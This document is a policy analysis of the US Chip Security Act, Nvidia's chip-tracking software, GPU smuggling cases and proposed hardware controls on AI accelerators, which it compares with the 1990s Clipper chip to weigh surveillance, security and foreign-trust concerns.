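The U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the commerce secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification in export-controlled advanced accelerators and computers containing them. These products would need the feature before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The rule would also apply if the Malaysian cloud company from the earlier example sold its accelerators to a neighbour. Licence holders would have to report to the government any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had a different user or showed signs of tampering.

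The bill also provided for stronger controls later. Within a year, the commerce secretary would have to study further features, including ways to verify what chips were computing and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The secretary could choose features to serve any national security or foreign policy objective, and would then have to make them compulsory within two years. The bill did not require a kill switch to disable chips remotely, but because shutting down a smuggled chip is one way to modify its functionality, the secretary could have required one without asking Congress again.

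The secretary could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. In return, the bill's sponsors raised the possibility of looser export rules. The secretary would have to report each year on whether chips with these features could go to more countries.

### What later drafts changed

Most of the bill's more intrusive parts disappeared over the next year. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, extended the first deadline to a year, allowed inspections as an alternative to electronic checks, and added a clause about kill switches. Huizenga offered the latest public version in June 2026 as an amendment to another bill, apparently the House's annual defence bill. It is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), and it differs from the original in these ways:

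| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What a check must establish | The chip's location | Whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Permitted methods | Any feasible form of location verification | On-site audits, company attestations, timed signals or other reliable methods |
| Stronger features later | Compulsory if the secretary finds them appropriate | The secretary may require them |
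| Study of ways to disable chips or verify their work | Required | Not mentioned |
| Chips covered | Those in certain export-control categories | Only those designed or marketed for data centres |
| Waiver | None | Possible if foreign competition becomes a serious problem |

The change in permitted methods means that the June text of the bill would not necessarily require controls built into chips. The Commerce Department could accept regular visits by auditors instead.

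Under the clause on kill switches, nothing in the bill directs the secretary to require a feature that may hinder a chip's performance, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The clause does not forbid the secretary to require such a feature, and the bill leaves the department's other export powers unchanged. The clause is therefore weaker than the ban that a foreign buyer who feared a kill switch would probably want.

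Some changes also made the bill less useful against smugglers. In the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, the final rule "includes" a requirement that companies report to the government whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is still in legal hands (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The June text says only that the rule "may include" this requirement. Without these reports, the department might not learn that a chip had failed its check.

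Rehman, who claims no legal experience, had two complaints about the March version that apply equally to the June version. First, audits need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knows the schedule could borrow chips for the day or move other evidence out of the building. Second, the government might take four years to require stronger features, two for the study and two for the rule, compared with three under the original bill. The first problem would be easy to fix with unannounced audits, which nuclear inspectors use for the same reason.

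The waiver shows that the drafters expected some resistance from buyers. The secretary could suspend the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and harmed national security, and if other export powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative explanation.

### China's accusation against the H20

The H20 was a weaker accelerator that Nvidia made to sell to Chinese data centres within US export limits. In April 2025 the US government blocked its sale, then reversed the decision in July after Nvidia lobbied for a waiver. At the end of July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia's representatives.

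The regulator demanded documents about an alleged back door, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. It claimed to have learned from unnamed American security experts that the H20 could be tracked and remotely disabled. CPO Magazine found no public evidence for the claim.

Nvidia denied it completely. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes a blog post in which the company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them. Nvidia also cited the Clipper chip as a warning, presumably meant more for Congress than for Beijing.

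Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to deny the accusation, because China had accounted for $17 billion, or 13%, of its sales in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Outsiders also cannot easily prove that a complicated chip has no hidden function. The altered number in Juniper's firewalls, for example, went unnoticed for three years. But the regulator had made a specific claim about a specific chip and offered no evidence that other researchers could test.

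American officials made the accusation easier to believe. On 5 August, Bloomberg Law's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) quoted a senior official on possible "software or physical changes" that would make chips easier to track. Both the official's remarks and the Chip Security Act concerned future chips, but a Chinese company deciding whether to depend on Nvidia for the next five years would still have had reason to care.

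Over the next two months, news reports said Chinese officials had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. Officials then reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

### Security fears or support for Chinese chips

China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and Huawei already sold accelerators comparable to the H20. This gave officials a reason to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips even if they did not believe the H20 had a back door. The reported order about the RTX Pro 6000D fits this explanation better than fear of a back door, since the July accusation concerned only the H20.

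Events involving the H200, a more powerful chip, support the same conclusion. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell it to China, and in January the Commerce Department issued rules for sales to approved customers, as Newsday reported. Foreign policy experts doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy it. But by March 2026 Nvidia was starting up production of H200s for customers in China, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

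The H200 belongs to the same generation of Nvidia chips as the H20, so if Chinese officials had found a kill switch in the H20, they would have had good reason to keep out the H200 too. But Nvidia's production plans suggest that the company expected officials to accept some risk to get a better chip than Chinese companies could make. The plans do not show how many H200s Beijing let in, or for what uses.

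China's security fears were probably sincere for military and government computers, where most countries would hesitate to rely on a rival's hardware. For ordinary companies, the wish to help Huawei and other Chinese chip makers explains the pattern better. The two motives reinforced each other, because every American proposal to track chips gave Chinese officials another argument for buying Chinese chips.

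### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in. Nvidia had demonstrated it privately but had not yet released it. According to the report, which ran in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, customers could choose whether to install the software.

Nvidia described the software mainly as a way for data-centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs. It would also measure how long a chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers, the method most researchers favour for chip tracking. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips, which are better at signing reports about themselves than earlier generations, and was looking at options for older chips. The company later called the software Fleet Intelligence.

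Seven months earlier, Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track chips after selling them. Independent software experts told Reuters that the company could add location verification without making its products less secure. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* that the Act's compulsory location checks could weaken the systems that American chips run. Any added software can contain mistakes, but a chip that only signs a number and sends it back gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that accepts shutdown commands.

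Smugglers will not install an optional tool, but it could still help investigators indirectly. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS, the export-control agency, had "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. If honest customers reported their chips' locations, BIS could concentrate on the rest.

### The smuggling cases

Smuggling prosecutions gave the bill new momentum in March 2026. In the largest case, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

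Gerut also describes two smaller cases. In one, prosecutors said that Hon Ning Ho and a partner set up a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, and shipped 400 of Nvidia's A100 accelerators to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators stopped two further shipments, which included 50 H200s.

In the other case, prosecutors accused three people of running a group chat called "GPU Partnership", where they discussed how to pass off buyers in China as companies in Thailand. They allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained restricted chips. When one of them drafted a sales pitch, another replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." One company's compliance checks stopped that order and a second one for 500 servers.

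Location verification would have helped in only some of these cases. In the group-chat case, ordinary customer checks stopped the servers before delivery. The 400 A100s reached China, and their failure to reply quickly enough to be in Malaysia or Thailand might have alerted investigators. But A100s are two generations older than Blackwell, and the attestation behind Fleet Intelligence does not work on them. The Chip Security Act also would not affect chips already smuggled into China.

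On 26 March, a week after the Supermicro charges, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the case had made the bill more urgent. The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said the country needed to be confident that its chips would not end up with the Chinese military.

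Gerut reports that Congress was also giving BIS an extra $44 million for traditional enforcement, and that the administration had requested enough staff in 2027 to double the export-control workforce. BIS had announced nearly $420 million in semiconductor-related penalties and forfeitures over the previous year, but most of that came from two cases about chipmaking equipment and design technology, not smuggled accelerators.

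### Whether tracking is feasible

That March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's view in an interview on 12 November, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this.

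As the bill's sponsor, Foster had an interest in telling the story this way, but Nvidia's own product supports his account. The company had built a basic form of location verification three months before the association objected. By March the bill also allowed audits, which companies already knew how to arrange.

The association had a better case for the word "untested", because no regulator had checked the location of hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might cheat. The association also speaks for many companies, and some may have less suitable hardware than Nvidia's. A requirement that is technically feasible for Nvidia could still be expensive for a smaller competitor, though Nvidia makes most of the accelerators in question.

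### The 2027 defence bill

The sponsors' best chance of passing the Chip Security Act in 2026 was to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Lawmakers often add other measures to it because few members want to vote against the whole bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee formally submitted its version of the defense bill on 15 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). A month later, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office, cited several unnamed sources who expected a package of amendments to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. It added that much about the Senate bill remained undecided.

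China objected within days. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served no one's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Liu also accused the United States of politicising trade and technology and of holding back Chinese companies. This statement was about access to American technology, whereas China's complaint against the H20 a year earlier was about the danger of using it. China could consistently hold both positions, but they would call for different responses from Washington.

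MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate's bill was stalled. In mid-November negotiators were still discussing the Chip Security Act, and Rehman expected a final text in December. On 30 November Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said the defence bill should include restrictions to keep advanced American technology from China.

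Senator Tim Scott, a Republican from South Carolina, chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which received Cotton's bill in May 2025. On 3 December 2026, Scott first signalled support for a group of bills that would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico, which called this a significant endorsement, but does not list the bills. Scott's support removes one likely obstacle, but both chambers still have to pass the same text and the president has to sign it.

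At a hearing of Scott's committee that day, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He also said Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Both statements could be true, because distributors and false buyers can divert a chip after Nvidia has sold it legally.

### Compulsory tracking by Nvidia

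Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" based outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that these customers will have to use the software to verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. The software is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

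Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date. Nvidia can enforce such a rule without a new law because cloud companies want its newest chips and technical support. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a similar arrangement, in which cloud providers reportedly had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

But the announcement covered only neoclouds, and some of the alleged smugglers had posed as other kinds of business, such as a fake property company in Florida, which would not have had to install the software. Nvidia could also drop the requirement at any time, whereas only Congress could repeal a law. And because Nvidia runs the servers itself, it has the conflict of interest that CSET warned about.

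Nvidia also said it would apply the Commerce Department's new rule on remote access to its servers worldwide. The department announced the rule on 16 November to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting chips abroad, which location checks cannot detect.

On 5 December 2026, these measures had the following status:

| Measure | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Export limits on advanced accelerators | Law | In force |
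| Rule on remote access to chips abroad | Government regulation | Announced in November |
| Compulsory checks for diverted chips, under the Chip Security Act | Bill | Under negotiation as part of the defence bill |
| Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds | Nvidia policy | Announced, with no start date |
| Compulsory operating licences | Planned bill | Foster intends to introduce it in 2027 |

Foster's planned bill would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, reviving the half of the 2025 proposal that the Chip Security Act left out. The details are not public, but under the original plan, unlicensed chips would not start. Under the Chip Security Act, a chip that failed a location check would keep running while somebody investigated.

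## Where the comparison with Clipper holds and where it fails

Opponents of AI chip controls cite Clipper as a warning against any built-in feature that serves a government, while supporters say their proposals avoid its mistakes. Both sides often argue about "chip controls" in general, although a location check, an operating licence and a monitor that reports on computations would give a government very different powers.

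### Who cites Clipper

In August 2025 Nvidia published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in response to China's accusation that somebody could track and disable the H20. In the post, David Reber wrote that Clipper "represented everything wrong with built-in backdoors". He argued that it had created central weak points for attackers to exploit and had made users doubt the security of their systems. He compared a kill switch in a GPU to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

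Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. According to Transformer, the company regards tracking and back doors as the same problem, because either could reduce its market share by making foreign customers distrust its chips.

Reber did accept optional software that the customer controls. That December, Nvidia stressed that customers could choose whether to install its monitoring service and that the program on their computers would be open source. A year later, it made the service compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Those companies still know the software is there, but it no longer meets Reber's condition that it be optional.

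The flaw Matt Blaze found in Clipper in 1994 let users keep the government out by using false LEAFs, but did not help anyone listen to other people's calls. Several critics misdescribe it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy writes that it allowed unauthorised access through the back door, and an opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, makes much the same claim. The wiretap software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges would be a better example of such access, because intruders did use it to spy on people.

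China's state broadcaster, CGTN, also made the comparison in *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025). The article said the US government had wanted Clipper in all electronic devices, but Clipper was a voluntary standard for telephones. It also said the Chip Security Act provided for a remote kill switch, but the bill at that time required only a study that might have led to one.

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), which supports on-chip controls, contrasts Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave, a component that keeps unauthorised software off iPhones and protects their owners' data. The Enclave shows that people will accept a chip that restricts them if it also protects them. But iPhone owners benefit when the Enclave deters thieves, whereas the owner of an AI chip gets little from a feature that enforces export rules.

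The most direct reply to the critics comes from an advocacy group that supports the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives three differences between Clipper and a location check that uses timed signals: the check needs no new hardware, it cannot read anybody's data, and companies would run it openly. The first difference matters least, since the Clinton administration also tried to move key escrow into software. The second is the most important, but it does not apply to every feature:

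| | What the overseer learns | When | Can the overseer stop the device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | What the callers say | During a wiretap | No |
| Location check | Roughly where the chip is | Routinely, for every covered chip | No |
| Operating licence | Which owners have applied for renewal | At each renewal | Yes |
| Workload monitoring | Facts about the computation, such as its size | During or after a training run | Only together with another feature |

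### Trust in the design and the overseer

Clipper depended on a secret cipher, but location checks and licences need only secret keys. Designers can publish how the server times a reply and how the chip checks a licence, so outsiders can look for mistakes before the feature is in millions of chips.

Owners of Clipper devices also had to trust the escrow agents with their keys. Owners of AI chips with a location check would have to trust whoever runs the landmark servers, but only with the results of the checks.

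The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says these results would place a chip within about 50 miles. It argues that Nvidia's monitoring tools already collect more sensitive information, such as power use that could reveal when a company is training a model. The comparison is fair as far as the data goes, but customers use those tools to keep their own data centres working, while a compulsory check would serve the US government.

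A location check is in one way more intrusive than Clipper. The escrow agents were supposed to release a key only for a particular wiretap, whereas the check would cover every exported accelerator, whether or not anybody suspected its owner. This seems acceptable for goods a company buys under an export licence, since the licence already restricts where they may go, but it would be much harder to justify for telephones.

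Workload monitoring resembles Clipper most closely, because the overseer wants to know what somebody's machine is doing. O'Gara and colleagues, who support such features, warn that governments could use them to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. A count of operations reveals little, but a program that examines training data might have access to medical records or private messages. The owner's privacy would then depend on how much the program reported. Owners would need to know who could change that program, just as Clipper's critics wanted to know who could change the rules for releasing keys.

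### Foreign buyers

Clipper's potential customers could easily download PGP for free, buy a foreign product, or go without encryption, as most people did. But a company that wants to train a large AI model needs accelerators, and Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones.

China is the main source of competing chips. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips a year, while annual Chinese demand for the H20 was about 1.8 million. Transformer reported efforts to triple China's output within a year. If Huawei's output had tripled, it would still have met only a third of that demand, with nothing left for export. These figures come from advocates and the industry is changing fast, but the shortage they describe is large.

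*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that built-in controls would lead governments in Asia, the Middle East and Europe to start looking for suppliers whose chips did not report to Washington. The paper compares AI chips with the F-35, an American fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the F-35 partly because of American control over its software and partly because of its cost.

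CSIS also says that Clipper caused commercial losses for American technology companies, and that European and Asian firms marketed alternatives to it. The evidence from the 1990s is weaker, because foreign firms gained from American export limits on encryption, but nobody could measure the losses from escrow itself. The F-35 is a better precedent for CSIS's argument, because its buyers worried about losing the use of aircraft they had already paid for.

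That worry applies much more to licences than to location checks. A cloud company in Malaysia might accept a location check in return for a dependable supply of chips. It would have more reason to refuse a licence that Washington had to renew every 90 days, because its existing data centre, as well as its next order, would then depend on American policy.

Supporters of location checks reply that foreign buyers would be worse off without them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that if the government cannot tell where chips go, it must either block sales to countries with a smuggling problem or let the smuggling continue. With reliable checks, it could allow sales to more countries. The Clinton administration similarly offered better export terms to companies that promised key recovery. Better terms are less certain this time, since the original Chip Security Act only required an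 annual report on whether chips with the new features could go to more places.

Tracking may make little difference in China itself. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. It had let some in, and several big internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. Beijing was therefore limiting imports even without compulsory tracking. Tang and Tran (2026) had already concluded in February, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, that H200 sales did not seem to be altering China's push to make its own chips. If Congress dropped the tracking rule, it would probably win back few Chinese customers.

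### Enforcement against the owner

Blaze objected that a wiretapper cannot reject a false LEAF, so a Clipper chip had to enforce the rule against its own owner. A landmark server takes part in the exchange and rejects any reply with the wrong signature, so a smuggler cannot find an acceptable one by trial and error. Blaze needed about 65,000 guesses to get past Clipper's checksum, while forging a typical modern signature would take around 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any computer could perform.

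But the server cannot force a chip to reply, and a missing reply does not prove that the chip has gone to China. CSIS points out that large cloud companies do not run all their chips at once and that some secure data centres have no internet connection. Someone therefore has to visit the data centre to check whether the chip is still there.

An operating licence addresses the problem of chips that stop reporting, because a chip without a valid licence stops working. Enforcement then depends again on hardware in the owner's possession. A smuggler would not need to forge a licence if they could disable the part of the chip that checks it, or the clock used to determine when it has expired. A blogger, struct (2024), likens such controls to digital rights management, the technology meant to stop people from copying films and games. Blaze had made a similar comparison about Clipper.

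FlexHEG, the sealed enclosure that would enforce rules on the chip itself, relies on the hardware even more. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) presents this as good for privacy, since governments would not need chip registries, location tracking or even inspectors. But they would need hardware that no owner could defeat. The memo suggests two protections unlike anything proposed for AT&T's telephone. Batteries would keep the sensors running when the chip is unplugged, and nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperatures, would destroy the chip if somebody broke in.

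Owners could try to deceive a workload monitor without opening any hardware. O'Gara and colleagues describe how owners might add pointless calculations so that training looked like some other task, or divide a training run among several data centres. If chips could connect only within small groups, an owner could tamper with a few of them to pass results between groups, which would be much cheaper than tampering with every chip.

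How much evasion matters depends on the control's purpose. In an interview with Tavenner, Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said that export enforcement aims to break up large smuggling rings, because stopping all smuggling would be impossible. A smuggler who hides a few hundred accelerators has far fewer than the 100,000 or more that a leading company may use to train one model. Evasion mattered more for Clipper, because the people who avoided it would include the criminals police most wanted to listen to. It would matter even more for a ban on advanced AI, because one hidden data centre might be enough to defeat the ban.

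Controls built into AI chips would also be harder to avoid than Clipper was. Criminals could buy a telephone without Clipper, but anyone who wants Nvidia's newest chip has to take whatever features it contains.

### Stolen keys, mass shutdowns and political pressure

A thief who stole Clipper's escrowed keys could have decrypted past and future calls. A location check has no comparable store of secrets. A thief might steal its results, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns could include the locations of chips in sensitive government and military systems. That would do real harm, but much less than exposing the content of people's conversations.

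The Center also warns that attackers could disable American chips in large numbers. This fear is reasonable if the chips need a licence to run or accept a remote shutdown command. It doesn't apply to a program that can only sign a number and send it back, although a mistake in the program might still let attackers into the computer.

The harm from a failure of the licensing system would depend partly on how renewal dates are spread. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators with 90-day licences. If the renewal dates are spread evenly, a breakdown at the licensing office stops about 1,100 chips a day, and the company has time to report the problem. If all the licences expire on the same day, a breakdown that day might stop the whole data centre.

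The CyberScoop article concerns another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, order leading AI companies to install a means of shutting down their systems. The article concedes that the comparison with Clipper has limits: Clipper threatened the confidentiality of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. Victims would notice a shutdown immediately, whereas someone whose calls the government had decrypted might never find out. Abuse of a kill switch would therefore be harder to hide, but people who depended on the service could suffer before anyone corrected it. (The article also says that the Chip Security Act mandates a kill switch in chips, which the June 2026 text does not.)

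A government might also use its powers openly. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, describes tracking and remote disabling as an enormous transfer of power to the United States. This seems right for licences. Washington can already refuse to sell a country more accelerators, but a licensing system would also let it threaten to shut down the ones the country had bought years before. In a trade dispute, the threat alone might be enough to get what it wanted. Clipper gave the government no such power, and its opponents feared secret misuse against individuals rather than a public decision against a foreign country's whole economy.

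A location check gives the U.S. government much less power, but if the check shows that a company has moved its chips, officials can still refuse to let the company buy more.

### If dangerous AI needs less hardware

A particular AI capability requires less hardware as chips and algorithms improve. CNAS argues that export controls must therefore cover more and more chips to keep the same capability out of reach. A ban on advanced AI would have the same problem, and it would affect privacy as well as trade.

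*Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes chip-level controls to prevent superintelligence, argues that AI chips are easier to manage than uranium because they can contain their own security features, such as one that lets a chip connect only to others on an approved list. But physics sets a minimum amount of enriched uranium for a bomb, and nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model.

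MIRI's draft agreement would leave clusters no more powerful than 16 H100s unmonitored. The largest of these would need about five years to reach the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a dangerous model every year, then after four years a single H100 could train one in the same five years, and the coalition would have to monitor individual accelerators. Two or three years after that, it would have to monitor the best gaming graphics cards too.

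Monitoring would then move from data centres into homes. A location check on a gaming computer would show the overseer roughly where its user lived, and a workload monitor would run on the same machine where that person kept letters and photographs. In the United States, this would raise constitutional doubts like those Michael Froomkin had about compulsory key escrow for private individuals.

This argument assumes, among other things, that algorithms would keep improving quickly under a ban. Researchers often need large computers to test new methods, so a ban might slow them down, though they would keep the knowledge they already had.

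Another assumption is that small machines could do the work. A gaming card has far less memory than an H100, and a group that had to wait five years might give up or get caught. But O'Gara and colleagues expect better methods for training one model on computers in different places. These could let people combine many small machines and might force governments to widen their monitoring even if algorithms did not improve.

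The argument also assumes that a model of a given ability stays equally dangerous over time. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect the most powerful models to be the main source of risk, so they would tolerate some unmonitored computing and think governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs. Their reasoning is persuasive if approved developers keep making better AI, since their systems could help defend against weaker ones. But under a ban, nobody would be allowed to build stronger systems for defence, and a forbidden model trained on modest hardware could be the most powerful in the world.

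Governments could avoid putting a monitor in every home computer by banning sales of the most powerful graphics cards to the public, restricting research on algorithms, or accepting more risk. Some of these choices would also limit people's freedom.

### Proposed safeguards

Designers of chip controls have suggested ways to prevent abuse, and Clipper's history is a useful test of them.

Open designs would avoid the secrecy that limited outside review of Clipper. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says the devices it proposes would have to be fully open source and open to audit. Clipper's reviewers had little more than a month to study a secret cipher, whereas anybody could study an open design for years. But publishing a design does not expose every backdoor. The formula for Dual EC was public, yet its users could not tell whether somebody knew the number that would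 let them predict its output. Aarne and Petrie therefore want rival countries to justify each design choice to one another.

Owners would also need evidence that the finished chip matched the published design. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing perhaps one device in a thousand. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into the supply, inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one. With only 10, the chance would be about 1%. Sampling would help against an attacker who wanted to train a forbidden model, because that would take many altered devices, but stealing an existing model might take only one.

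Splitting a chip's licensing key between two American agencies would repeat a weakness of Clipper's escrow, because both agencies would answer to the president. Other ways of dividing control could avoid this. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips could require agreement from several parties. If these were different countries, as in the FlexHEG proposal, the president could not order the other countries to sign.

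Aarne and Petrie also consider a design for two blocs that do not trust each other's hardware. Each bloc would make its own security processor, and all data would pass through both. If the processors' outputs differed, the device would lock. This might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the device's cost. The design would stop either bloc from secretly loosening the rules, but a bloc that had hidden a fault in its own processor could trigger that fault to lock everybody's chips.

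No such international arrangement exists for the location checks that Congress is considering. The United States alone would make the rules, even if an independent company ran the servers.

Collecting little data is a stronger safeguard than promising to use data well. With Clipper, only procedures limited what investigators did with a unit key. A location check cannot reveal a company's training data, because the chip never sends it. That protection lasts only as long as the software stays the same. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would let the commerce secretary require more features.

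Legal limits are the safeguard most like what officials said about Clipper. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill does not require them. Officials in 1994 similarly said only that they did not intend to make key escrow compulsory. A ban on remote shutdown would be better, especially if owners could sue when officials broke it, a right that Clipper's procedures did not give people under surveillance. Even with such a ban, foreign owners would have to rely on American courts, and Congress could repeal it.

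An expiry date can protect a chip's owner or harm them, depending on what expires. Clipper's unit keys never expired. Making permission to inspect a chip end automatically would correct this failure, as would a law that required location checks for five years and then lapsed unless Congress renewed it. But a chip stops working when its operating licence expires, so the owner suffers if the government does nothing. FlexHEG's permanent set of basic rules would partly protect owners from this.
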